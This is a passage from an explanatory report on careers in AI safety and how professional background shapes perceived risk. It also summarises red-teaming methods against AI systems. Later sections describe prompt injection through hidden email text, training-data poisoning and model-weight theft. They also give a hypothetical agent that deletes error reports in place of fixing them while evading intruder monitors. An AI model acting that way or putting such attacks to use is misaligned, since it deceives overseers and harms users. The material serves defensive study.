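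Job advertisements show that AI companies want platform experience. Two from Anthropic describe jobs in which most of the work would be familiar to someone who had done the same job at a social network. In *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), the main task is to catch people who use Anthropic's models for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a social media term for networks of fake accounts that work together. The analyst also deals with election interference, stalking and surveillance, and may have to work weekends around major elections. *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* covers human trafficking, sextortion, bullying and harassment.

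The main change is that analysts at an AI company may read private requests for help writing a post, whereas at a social network they usually read posts that other people can see. Anthropic also expects analysts to write prompts that have a model do some of the reviewing, and to work with engineers on automatic detection. That suits people who designed a platform's enforcement systems better than people who mainly applied its rules.

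### Subject specialists

Weapons specialists have the most visible route. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing misuse, including posts on explosives and nuclear weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*, the company wants real-world expertise and the work "is not coding", but subject expertise is not always enough. For its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) role, Anthropic wants a degree or professional experience in physics or a nuclear field, and also requires experience of trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform. The analyst reads real conversations and decides quickly whether someone is a student or a threat.

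People with an intelligence background can enter through investigative jobs. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026) works on the Threat Intelligence team and looks for attempts to misuse the company's models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Anthropic also accepts threat intelligence experience for the election post. For biologists who would rather do research, MATS opened its first biosecurity track in autumn 2026. One mentor there says they will not debug code but offers guidance on pandemic preparedness and policy.

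Clinicians' routes into these jobs are harder to trace. None of these advertisements lists medical training as a qualification, although Anthropic would accept a degree in health physics, the science of radiation protection, for the nuclear post. Doctors may advise AI companies as consultants or test models on short contracts, and such work would rarely appear on a careers page.

### Contract testers

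Contract work has the lowest entry requirements. July AI, a San Francisco data marketplace, recruits writers and storytellers on four- to eight-week contracts to trick an unnamed frontier lab's newest model into giving unsafe answers. Another version of its advertisement said "No Previous Tech Experience Needed". The staffing firm HireArt has a similar entry-level post for strong writers, *AI Red Teaming Generalist*, also for an unnamed developer.

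Other suppliers want proof of skill. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer* must already have jailbroken frontier models and be able to write Python scripts, and the company values participation in jailbreaking competitions. A degree isn't among the essential requirements, so this is probably the closest modern equivalent to the route Inie's self-taught interviewees might have taken.

### Four advertisements compared

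The table compares one advertisement for each of four routes. The first advertisement also covers much of the machine learning route, because Anthropic uses the same general criteria for its AI Safety and AI Security fellows and considers applicants for both by default.

| | AI Security Fellow, Anthropic | Integrity & Authenticity analyst, Anthropic | Radiological & Nuclear analyst, Anthropic | AI red teamer, July AI |
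|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required experience | Fluent Python; no minimum years | Trust and safety, enforcement or threat intelligence; building review systems; data analysis; generative AI products | Physics or nuclear degree and/or related work; enforcement on a large platform | Writing, storytelling or other creative work |
| Helpful extras | Penetration testing, reported vulnerabilities, bug bounties, machine learning experiments | Investigations across platforms, election or privacy law, Python | Weapons non-proliferation, threat intelligence, data analysis | None in the opening description |
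| Tests and checks | References, technical assessments, interviews, research discussion | None described | None described | Online application |
| Harms named | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" | Influence operations, election interference, stalking, surveillance | Radiological and nuclear weapons | "Unsafe or unintended" responses |
| Location and eligibility | US, UK or Canada, with existing right to work | Remote-friendly within the US | Washington DC or remote | San Francisco or remote; US citizens |

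The fellowship is the most open to young people. A 22-year-old who has found serious flaws in public software could be chosen over a manager with 20 years in security, especially if the manager no longer writes code. A penetration tester who relies on ready-made tools and can't program has no chance of getting in.

Anthropic's election post effectively excludes people who left a platform in 2022 and haven't worked with generative AI since. It may also exclude outsourced moderators, who have read more abusive material than almost anyone but rarely got to design a review system. Even fewer people are likely to qualify for the nuclear post because it combines two unusual careers. A physicist from a weapons laboratory is unlikely to have moderated content, and few moderators know how uranium enrichment works. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't have every qualification, so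 it may end up hiring someone with one of the two backgrounds and teaching them the other.

July AI is open to almost any American who writes well. Its description of the harm is the vaguest of the four. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) is more specific. Its testers look for harmful content, jailbreaks, leaks of personal information and bias, using a list of failure types they receive in advance.

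In all the Anthropic job posts, the company has decided which harm matters before anyone applies. If a survey found that former platform staff at AI companies worry most about elections and harassment, the reason might be their training, or it might be that their companies hired them to work on those problems.

### Applying without contacts, a visa or savings

Personal networks matter most in research hiring. MATS requires two references, and in its data, references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic letters are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An excellent pentester whose former colleagues all work at banks therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if those colleagues know the pentester's work very well.

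Some people in the field are trying to reduce this problem. People interviewed by MATS suggested that mentors give every fellow a standard evaluation to take away. Kairos, which runs training programmes, is building a shared directory of applicants and participants so that employers can find people whom another programme narrowly rejected. The directory would mainly help people who have already applied somewhere. For those who haven't, the organisers of the Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event held in Berkeley in September 2026, tried to introduce mid-career professionals to employers. They list limited networks, money and reputational risk among the main barriers to changing careers.

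MATS provides housing, food, travel and a $19,200 stipend, which cover most of the cost of moving to Berkeley for three months. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and lets them work remotely, but doesn't guarantee them a job afterwards. A recent graduate might accept that easily, but a senior security engineer with children and a mortgage would have to give up a permanent post for a four-month trial, so the most experienced people may be the least able to take the risk.

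Immigration rules also exclude some applicants. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many permanent staff. MATS arranges J-1 visas for the United States but offers no visa support for its London office. A penetration tester in Lagos without the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada can't join Anthropic's fellowship, but could apply to MATS in Berkeley or for Trajectory Labs' contract work, which is remote and open worldwide.

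## Why might a person's background change the risks they see?

Former platform staff may worry about harassment because of their training, because of the jobs AI companies hire them to do, or because it already concerned them when they chose platform work. If the worry comes from earlier training, a company can broaden its view of risk by hiring from more occupations, but if it comes from the present job, new recruits will soon worry about the same things as the people they replaced.

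Social scientists have looked into these explanations in business managers, toxicologists and scientists who judge nuclear risk.

### Seven possible mechanisms

Years of practice can make one kind of problem stand out. A structural engineer who walks into a restaurant may notice a crack above the door, while a fire inspector may notice chairs stacked in front of the exit. *How influential is experience*, a study of managers in large diversified firms, describes this effect in terms of mental models, which are simplified pictures of the world that determine what a person notices and ignores.

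Tools can have a similar effect without changing how anyone thinks. A toxicologist can feed a chemical to rats for two years and count the tumours, but has no comparable test for what small amounts of fifty chemicals do together over a lifetime. Cancer risks from single chemicals therefore get into reports and regulations more easily. Someone from another field using the same laboratory would probably produce equally lopsided results.

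Occupations also differ in what they accept as proof. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina called these differences "epistemic cultures" in a 1999 book that compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists spent much of their time working out how their detector could produce misleading results. When a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it and try again instead of finding out why. Groups with such different habits could easily disagree about whether an ambiguous warning sign counts as a finding.

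The evidence on low doses of radiation is ambiguous enough for scientists to disagree about what is safe. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes three competing models: radiation is harmless below some threshold, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose from zero, or small doses do disproportionate harm. The case for the proportional model has become stronger, but for decades scientists had to advise on safety limits without agreeing which model was right. The choice could change the cost of American nuclear programmes by more than a trillion dollars. A scientist who wants proof of harm before acting would set a looser limit than one who wants proof of safety, even if they agreed about all the data.

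Competition between occupations is another possible cause, because describing a problem can be a way of claiming it. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott called an occupation's recognised control over a type of problem its "jurisdiction". He gives the example of everyday unhappiness, which Americans once took to the clergy and later to neurologists and psychiatrists, who each described it differently. The psychologist Paul Slovic writes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that "whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution". An occupation that gets others to describe a risk in its own vocabulary is more likely to get the budget for it, which gives its members a reason to find that risk in many places.

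A person's current duties can change which risks they notice, even with almost no training. Someone who has just become an office fire warden, and would take the blame for a fire, will probably notice the chairs in front of the exit within a day. If the duties are the cause, the concern should fade after the person hands over the role.

An employer's interests can affect which risks its employees see. A chemist whose salary comes from sales of a solvent has a reason to doubt that it is dangerous, and the doubt can be sincere. The employer also influences the chemist less directly, by deciding which data, projects and colleagues the chemist sees.

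Members of a group can share a view of risk because people who already held that view were more likely to join. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, asked several groups in Colorado and New Mexico to rate the risk of transporting nuclear waste from 1 (extreme) to 5 (none). Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, gave an average rating of 2.0, and scientists gave 3.0. The Sierra Club's rating probably reflects who joins, since the club attracts people who already worry about the environment. Occupations also attract people with particular views, and employers select again when they hire. People who disagree with their colleagues may also be the first to leave.

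### Managers who read the same case

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published the classic experiment on background and perception in 1958. They asked 23 middle managers to read a long description of a steel company and name the problem its new president should deal with first. Six of the managers worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs, according to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a book chapter on selective perception. Five of the six sales managers (83%) named sales as the main problem, compared with five of the 17 others (29%).

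That is a gap of 54 percentage points, but it comes from very few people. If a manager's department made no difference, at least five of the ten people who named sales would be sales executives about 3.5% of the time by chance. If one of the five sales executives who named sales had named something else, that figure would be 13%, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

The experiment also can't show why the sales executives answered as they did. They were judging another company's problems, so they presumably weren't defending a budget or protecting an employer. But the gap could have come from their sales experience, their current sales duties or whatever temperament had led them into sales.

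Thirty years later, Walsh's *Selectivity and Selective Perception* (1988) tested the idea with more detailed measures. He recorded managers' entire work histories instead of only their current departments. He also measured their belief structures (roughly, the categories in which they thought about business) and how they used information in a loosely defined decision problem. He concluded that the managers "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors", contrary to what most researchers then believed.

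Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replicated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* (1997) and attributed the studies' different conclusions to their different procedures. Managers saw a broader range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. A sales executive who can name only one problem may well choose sales, but could also list late deliveries and poor bookkeeping if asked for ten. Dearborn and Simon's result may therefore reflect what people put first more than what they are able to see. For the same reason, occupations will probably differ more in surveys where people name the single greatest risk from AI than in surveys where they rate a list of risks.

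Beyer and colleagues still found some effect of background, though not quite the expected one. Most of the relationships between experience and perception were negative, so managers with experience in an area tended to see less of some problems. They called this "selective imperception". They found no support for Walsh's theory that experience affects perception by changing a manager's belief structure. If selective imperception also happens in AI companies, the risks specialists overlook could matter more than the ones they focus on.

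Current colleagues may shape the risks a person sees more than their past career does. Chattopadhyay, Glick and colleagues (1999), in *Determinants of executive beliefs*, found that influence from other executives explained senior executives' beliefs better than experience in particular business functions did. By analogy, a penetration tester who joins a team of alignment researchers might gradually adopt the team's worries. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether this had happened or the team had hired only penetration testers who already agreed with it.

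### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists are a useful comparison because they share a field but work for employers with different interests. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) summarises a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The full version appeared in 1992, when Neil published as Nancy Kraus. One question was whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it does so in animals.

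*Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports Canadian toxicologists' answers to the same question in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports British toxicologists' answers from 1994. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed.

| Survey | Toxicologists surveyed | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between industry and universities |
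|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% | 27 points |
| Canada | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 16 points |
| Britain | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 10 points |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, but the gap was smaller in each later survey. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 20 points for Canada and 13 for Britain, so either gap could be due to chance. The three results are more convincing together than any one alone because they are in the same direction. But only about a third of the Canadian and British toxicologists returned the questionnaire, and those who did may not be typical.

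Employer interests are the obvious explanation, since a chemical company could lose sales if regulators treat tumours in rats as a warning about people. Answers to a more general question, which did not mention cancer, support this explanation. 51.7% of British industry toxicologists agreed that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict human reactions, compared with 36.9% of academics. American industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than others in animal tests in general, and were less confident than others only when a test had found evidence of cancer. Neil and colleagues call the difference between employers an "affiliation bias".

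Professional knowledge could produce the same pattern. In the British survey, 85.5% of toxicologists thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some chemicals cause cancer only through effects that occur at high doses. Someone who tests products for a living would know this problem well, and might reasonably trust animal studies as a general guide while discounting some of the tumours they find. British industry toxicologists had more experience of testing than academics, so their greater doubts could come from their work as well as from their employers' interests.

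Some of the other British answers fit neither explanation. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry staff to rate suntanning and alcohol as moderate or high risks, and most chemical companies have no stake in either. A general difference in outlook seems more likely, and gender may be part of it. For 27 of the 29 hazards, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. Gender would probably explain only a small part of the 10-point gap on the cancer question. If women were 20 points more likely than men to agree, the difference in the share of women would account for about 3 of those points.

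The comparison between toxicologists and the public is better evidence for the effect of training. One of the first things toxicologists learn is that the dose makes the poison. More than four in five of the Canadian toxicologists rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day. Among the American public, fewer than half of the Portland residents and fewer than a quarter of a national sample rejected it. This difference closely matches what toxicology courses teach, though people who fear chemicals may also be less likely to study them.

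Toxicologists still disagreed widely about technical evidence. The Canadian and British questionnaires summarized four animal studies of bromoethane without naming the chemical, and respondents judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight Canadians and eight Britons agreed with the majority of an official American panel on all four. Among the Canadians, women and people who saw a high risk from nuclear power tended to find stronger evidence of cancer. Those two characteristics and two others together explained about 16% of the variation in judgements.

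In the British survey, toxicologists who had done experimental work for longer tended to find stronger evidence of cancer, but the correlation was only 0.19, so length of experience accounts for less than 4% of the variation in their judgments.

### Scientists who judge nuclear risk

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared 1,011 scientists and engineers by discipline and employer. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also perceived more environmental risk overall and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

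Scientists' employers were related to how much nuclear risk they saw, independently of their discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Barke and Jenkins-Smith report that the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but they could still be small. With two groups of 500 people, a difference of about a tenth of a point on a five-point risk scale could pass the same test.

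The respondents appear to be the scientists from the survey that also covered the Sierra Club. Political conflict over nuclear waste had been intense in Colorado and New Mexico, which both have large federal nuclear facilities, so the differences between employers might be smaller elsewhere.

The gap may exist because biology teaches people to think about living things that radiation could harm, while physics teaches them how to control it. Politics could also explain the gap if life scientists were further to the left than physicists. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that some elite groups' concern about new technologies is partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of perceived nuclear risk among state legislators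 but not among scientists.

Gender is harder to rule out. In survey figures quoted by Discover, 88% of physicists and astronomers supported building more nuclear power plants, compared with 70% of all scientists. Support was 76% among men and 55% among women. Physics has a much higher proportion of men than the life sciences, so gender could explain part of the difference between disciplines, or the other way round.

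Statistical controls can reduce this selection problem but can't remove it. In a later study of scientists' views on radiation limits, Barke and colleagues compared staff of federal nuclear laboratories with scientists in the action network of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. They controlled for age, gender and field. But two physicists of the same age and sex may have held quite different opinions about nuclear power before one joined a weapons laboratory and the other joined the campaign.

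### Four parts of a group difference

Two groups can see different risks because of selection, training, role or employer. Through training, people learn what to notice, which tools to use and what counts as good evidence in their occupation. Their role includes their current duties and any pressure to defend their team's area of responsibility, although loyalty to an occupation can outlast a particular job. Their employer can influence them through its commercial interests and the information and colleagues it provides.

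Suppose that 60% of security staff and 30% of machine learning researchers name the theft of model weights as a top risk. An ideal study would have asked the same people at four points in their careers, and might have produced these invented figures:

| When the question is asked | Security staff | Machine learning researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 20% | 8 points |
| After training, before the present type of job | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
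| In that type of job, at similar employers | 53% | 28% | 25 points |
| In that type of job, at their present employers | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

In this example, selection accounts for 8 points of the final gap, training for 7, role for 10 and employer for 5. An ordinary survey of current staff would produce only the figures in the last row. The last row would be the same if training had no effect and selection accounted for 15 points, so a company couldn't use the survey to learn whether hiring people with different training would make much difference.

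The table simplifies real careers. Training might matter only for people whose jobs let them use it, in which case the effects of training and role can't simply be added together. Selection also continues throughout a career. If security staff who don't care about theft keep resigning, the remaining staff will look more worried every year even if nobody changes their mind. A proper study therefore has to follow individuals over time, including those who leave.

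### Studies that could separate the causes

In the 1950s, the psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed the workers in a factory, waited until 23 of them had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards, and surveyed them again. The new foremen had become more favourable to management, and the new stewards more favourable to the union. When some of the foremen later became ordinary workers again, their attitudes tended to revert. This is strong evidence that the role itself affected their attitudes, because neither the lasting effects of training nor the original selection of foremen would explain the reversal.

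A similar study could survey penetration testers before they join AI companies and again a year later, alongside a matched group who stay in their old jobs. If the share worried about AI systems pursuing unintended goals rose from 40% to 55% among those who moved and from 40% to 48% among those who stayed, the move would account for about 7 points of the 15-point rise. The other 8 would reflect things that affected both groups, such as news about AI. People may start to change their minds before they apply, so surveying them several times before the move would be better.

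Researchers could separate the effect of a person's role from that of their employer by comparing people who change duties within a company with people who move to the same job at another company. An experiment could isolate the effect of role more cleanly by giving everyone the same incident report and randomly making some responsible for security and others for user safety. But participants would hold that responsibility only for an afternoon, so the effect may be much weaker than that of a real job.

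The main obstacle to studying this in AI companies is the small number of people. If a quarter of job-changers gave a different answer after the move, a study would need about 190 job-changers to have a good chance of detecting a net shift of 10 percentage points. The 2025 field list counted 90 technical safety researchers at frontier companies, less than half that number.

Training programmes may be easier to study because they have many more applicants than places. MATS, for example, already has scores that could identify borderline applicants. Researchers could ask applicants which risks worry them before the decisions and again a year later, then compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference would mostly reflect the programme and the jobs it led to. Applicants would have to believe their answers could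 not affect their chances, or they might report the worries they thought MATS wanted to hear.

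## What do people from cybersecurity look for, and what do they tend to miss?

People from cybersecurity look for things that an intelligent opponent would want to steal, corrupt or shut down, and for the easiest way to do so. They are more likely to miss harm that happens when nobody is attacking, such as a hiring tool's bias against women. Most of the evidence comes from methods that security teams have published, so it reflects what their training and duties direct them to look for more than what they privately worry about.

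### The security method

A security team reviewing an assistant that reads and summarizes a company's email would begin by listing the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. Security workers usually sort these under confidentiality (the secrets in the mailbox), integrity (summaries that match the emails) and availability (a service that keeps running). Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that these categories still work for AI systems, although the assets now include training data and model weights.

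The team then assumes that a clever attacker wants those assets. In its threat model, it describes who the attacker is, what they are after, and what skills, money and access they have. A scammer with a free email account would try different attacks from a foreign intelligence agency. Before testing starts, the team and the system's owner agree on "rules of engagement", which cover what the testers may attack and who will hear about the results.

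Next, the team traces routes of attack. Microsoft's AI red team starts with possible real-world damage and works back to the paths that lead there (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). For the email assistant, the damage might be malicious software on an employee's computer. One path is an email with hidden text that makes the assistant show the employee a dangerous link.

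The testers rank what they find by how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage would follow. These invented figures show the idea:

| Flaw in the email assistant | Chance that someone exploits it this year | Damage if they do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated component lets outsiders into the server | 5% | £3,000,000 | £150,000 |
| Hidden text makes the assistant show a malicious link | 40% | £200,000 | £80,000 |
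| A user coaxes the assistant into writing an insult | 90% | £1,000 | £900 |

The least likely attack ranks first because it would do the most damage. Real teams often use rough labels such as "high" and "medium" instead of sums of money, but the reasoning is similar.

Finally, somebody fixes the flaws and the testers attack again. At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems but leaves fixing them to product teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the repeated rounds "break-fix cycles" and used them on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. Testers repeat the attack partly because a fix can introduce a new weakness.

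Security workers try to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and don't expect to make every attack impossible. A thief won't usually spend £50,000 to steal something that sells for £10,000, though a government might. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to think technical advances alone could "solve" AI safety. A researcher who worries about one irreversible catastrophe may find that attitude too relaxed, because raising the cost of an attack prevents the catastrophe only if no attacker is ever willing to pay it.

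### What the method finds in AI systems

A security team protects model weights, an obvious asset, by limiting who can copy the files and watching for unusual transfers. It also considers slower routes, such as an outsider imitating a model by asking it a very large number of questions. Theft is hard to undo. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can't fix a weakness in a model after releasing it openly, and the same would apply to a stolen copy.

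An attacker can also poison the data a model learns from. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) mentions a real case in which attackers did this to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, so that it labelled harmless files as dangerous. Poisoning is hard to catch because it happens while a company is collecting data, and the damage may appear only when customers use the finished model.

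No known defence fully prevents prompt injection, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to assume that a model which reads untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. A security worker who accepts this will focus less on whether someone can fool the model and more on what the model can access.

People from cybersecurity look for leaks in the whole product, including the tools connected to the model. In one Microsoft operation, testers combined several simple weaknesses in a product to run code and take private user data. Separately, outside researchers worked out the content of encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces the service sent. A tester who studied only the model would have missed this second problem, and retraining the model would not have helped, because the flaw was not in the model.

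Security teams also plan for insiders, the employees and contractors who already have access. In October 2025, ISACA, a professional body for auditors, security staff and others who manage technology risk, surveyed 2,963 people in these fields. It found that 35% expected insider threats and human error to be among the worries keeping them up at night in 2026. Frontier companies have recently been hiring for counterintelligence, which suggests that their managers share the concern.

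### Companies that left their models undefended

A few years ago, many businesses had security teams and machine learning teams but nobody who protected the models. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why. They asked about attacks that trick a model with specially made inputs, poison its training data, or extract information from it. Nearly half had not heard of such attacks, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a working model for them.

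Some interviewees thought security had little to do with them. "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields," one engineer said. A data science manager who worked on banking models described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never done a project with them. Others assumed the IT department or the web developers were responsible for protecting the model.

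The banking manager also believed that the security team would stop an attack before it reached the models. Mink and colleagues explain that this was wrong because the bank's clients could send the models questions and receive answers, so a dishonest client could extract data without breaking into anything. The security team could have done its usual job perfectly and still missed the attack. Hiring another conventional security worker might have made little difference unless that person also learned how models can leak data.

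Another interviewee, an engineer, thought an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to feed the model deceptive inputs, although the company offered the model to outsiders through a public interface. Most pentesters would have caught this mistake, because checking what an outsider can already reach is one of the first things they do.

Professional habits were part of the problem, but interviewees also had tight deadlines and small budgets. Some defences make a model less accurate, and one interviewee who worked on financial forecasts said a bank would not accept the lower accuracy because errors cost it money.

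The study is now mainly useful as history. Mink and colleagues recruited the interviewees on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and most worked on tasks such as sales forecasts and image classification. We can learn little from their answers about a frontier company in 2026 with a large security department. The recruitment notice did not mention security, which made it less likely to attract people who already cared about the subject. But the researchers interviewed no security staff, so their information about security teams comes only from colleagues who barely knew them.

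### How AI red teaming departs from security practice

Research suggests a similar split among professional testers. Sinha and colleagues compared 69 papers on cyber red teaming with 99 on AI red teaming, drawing on an earlier review. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on the terms of a test in advance, scanning the wider system for weaknesses, or attacking the ordinary software around the model.

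The split is probably less complete in practice. If a cyber red team attacked a model and published the result, reviewers might well have classified the paper as AI red teaming. Academic papers also tend to isolate one new technique, whereas a company's testers may try everything. Microsoft's red team, for example, attacks both models and ordinary software.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined what organisations had disclosed about six AI red teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Many of the exercises had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, without clearly saying who might cause the harm or how. A security team would normally settle this first, because otherwise testers can't tell whether a finding is important or just easy to produce.

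In some exercises, testers produced easy findings at the expense of others. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to a type of harm they could produce quickly. Subject specialists had much more time, and two companies described testing that lasted six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of team and resources can bias which risks an exercise covers. This is some of the more direct evidence that it matters who does the testing, but it doesn't separate the effect of occupation from other factors, since the specialists also had more time and sometimes better access to the model.

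The AI exercises also differed from security practice in how findings were reported. Security workers have established procedures for telling a company about a flaw, giving it time to fix the problem, and then warning others. Only three of the six AI exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led the company to withhold the model. The decisions to release may be less alarming than they sound, because the companies could have fixed the worst problems first.

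Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each studied. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harm, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if almost everyone agrees, as with leaked private data. Sixty-nine papers studied only dissentive risks, 19 studied only consentive ones, 14 studied both, and 2 studied neither. Feffer and colleagues thought researchers were putting too much effort into outputs that might be acceptable in some contexts.

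Many security workers probably prefer clear findings, such as a leaked password, to harms that people dispute, such as an offensive joke. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts see attacks made only with prompts as closer to stress testing than to traditional cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues note that critics fault jailbreak research for ignoring whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search. Asking that question can keep a company from spending months on a trivial problem. But a team that prefers undisputed harms may also give some forms of bias the lowest priority just because people disagree about them.

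Sinha and colleagues want cyber and AI red teams to merge because attackers will exploit a weak point regardless of which department is responsible for it. Opponents of merging argue that AI differs so much from other software that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Three people worked on both the Sinha paper and the 2024 study, so the two papers' agreement about the value of security practice is not independent confirmation.

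### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the email assistant also writes less accurate summaries of messages from people whose first language is not English. A manager who relies on the summaries may start to think those people are confused or careless. Nobody is exploiting anything, so the security team has no probability to put in the second column of its table, and it may not list the problem at all.

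Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cyber red teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, while AI systems can also harm people's mental health and society more widely. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the social systems around them. If they are right, a security team that copied current AI red teaming would still miss much of the harm to people and society.

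Emotional dependence would be even harder to find with the usual method. A lonely user might talk to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stop seeing friends. Each reply could be kind and within the rules, so a tester would have no single failure to reproduce. The user might also rank among the most satisfied customers in the company's data.

A model that pursues unintended goals poses a different problem because it is already inside the system. Sinha and colleagues describe this as the software itself becoming the adversary. An agent that has learned to make error reports disappear might delete them instead of fixing the errors. It would use a valid account and permissions the company had granted, so a monitor looking for intruders would find none.

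The record of Microsoft's red team suggests that security workers can broaden their view. The team formed in 2018 and at first looked mainly for conventional vulnerabilities and ways to evade older machine learning models. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, and a growing share of its work covered harms such as hate speech and bias. Its method now includes "benign" users who set off a harmful response by accident, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think is probably worse than an attacker getting the same response on purpose.

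Two of the five cases the team describes in detail have no attacker. In one, testers played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves. In the other, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand.

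The image test shows why bias is awkward for people used to security flaws. One harmful answer proves that a jailbreak can work, but testers need many pictures of bosses to show that an image generator is biased. With 50 images, the margin of error on the share of male bosses is about 14 percentage points either way. If 45 of the bosses were men, the generator would clearly be biased towards men, but 30 out of 50 could easily be chance. The testers would need about 400 images to bring the margin below 5 points, and they would still have to decide what the right share was.

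The old framework also fits some of these cases badly. Microsoft's team describes each operation with categories from a widely used catalogue of attacks, and it filed the conversations with distressed users under "Defense Evasion". Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts isn't trying to evade a defence. The team still ran the test, but the label may make such cases harder for colleagues to find and compare later.

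This evidence is encouraging, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish and does not report how many problems the team missed. Because the team also works with the company's responsible AI office and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, we can't tell whether people with security backgrounds thought of the distressed user themselves or got the idea from someone else.

For *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers, surveyed 856 security professionals in May 2026, all of whom used AI at work. Their main concerns about more autonomous AI in security operations were problems that can occur without an attacker: over-reliance on its recommendations (62%) and undetected errors that could spread quickly (61%).

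Those answers don't show that security workers would notice bias or emotional dependence. They were asked about AI tools in their own work, and half said that human decision-makers take the blame if an AI recommendation is wrong. In an earlier study, ISC2 asked 16,029 professionals about the biggest challenges of the past year. The most common answer, given by 51% according to Channel Insider's *ISC2 Report*, was AI-powered social engineering, an attack that uses AI to trick people into giving away money, passwords or access.

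ISACA's 2026 poll covered more than 3,400 people, including auditors and privacy staff as well as security workers. They most often named false or misleading information as a risk (82%), followed by privacy breaches (74%), social engineering (60%), loss of intellectual property (58%) and job displacement (42%), according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Job displacement doesn't require an attacker, and misinformation can be accidental. Bias and unintended goals are not among these five risks, which fits the criticism, though either could have ranked just below them or not have been an option in the poll.

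### Models as insiders

Security workers can fairly answer part of the criticism by pointing out that they already plan for people who have authorized access but can't be fully trusted. A bank, for example, limits how much a clerk can pay out, records every payment, and has a second person approve large ones. It can do this without knowing whether the clerk is dishonest, careless or being blackmailed.

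Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this reasoning to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay posted on 10 October 2026. Nadella (2026) argued that companies should treat frontier models as insider risks, whether or not the models are malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He concluded that the controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model, and traced this to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

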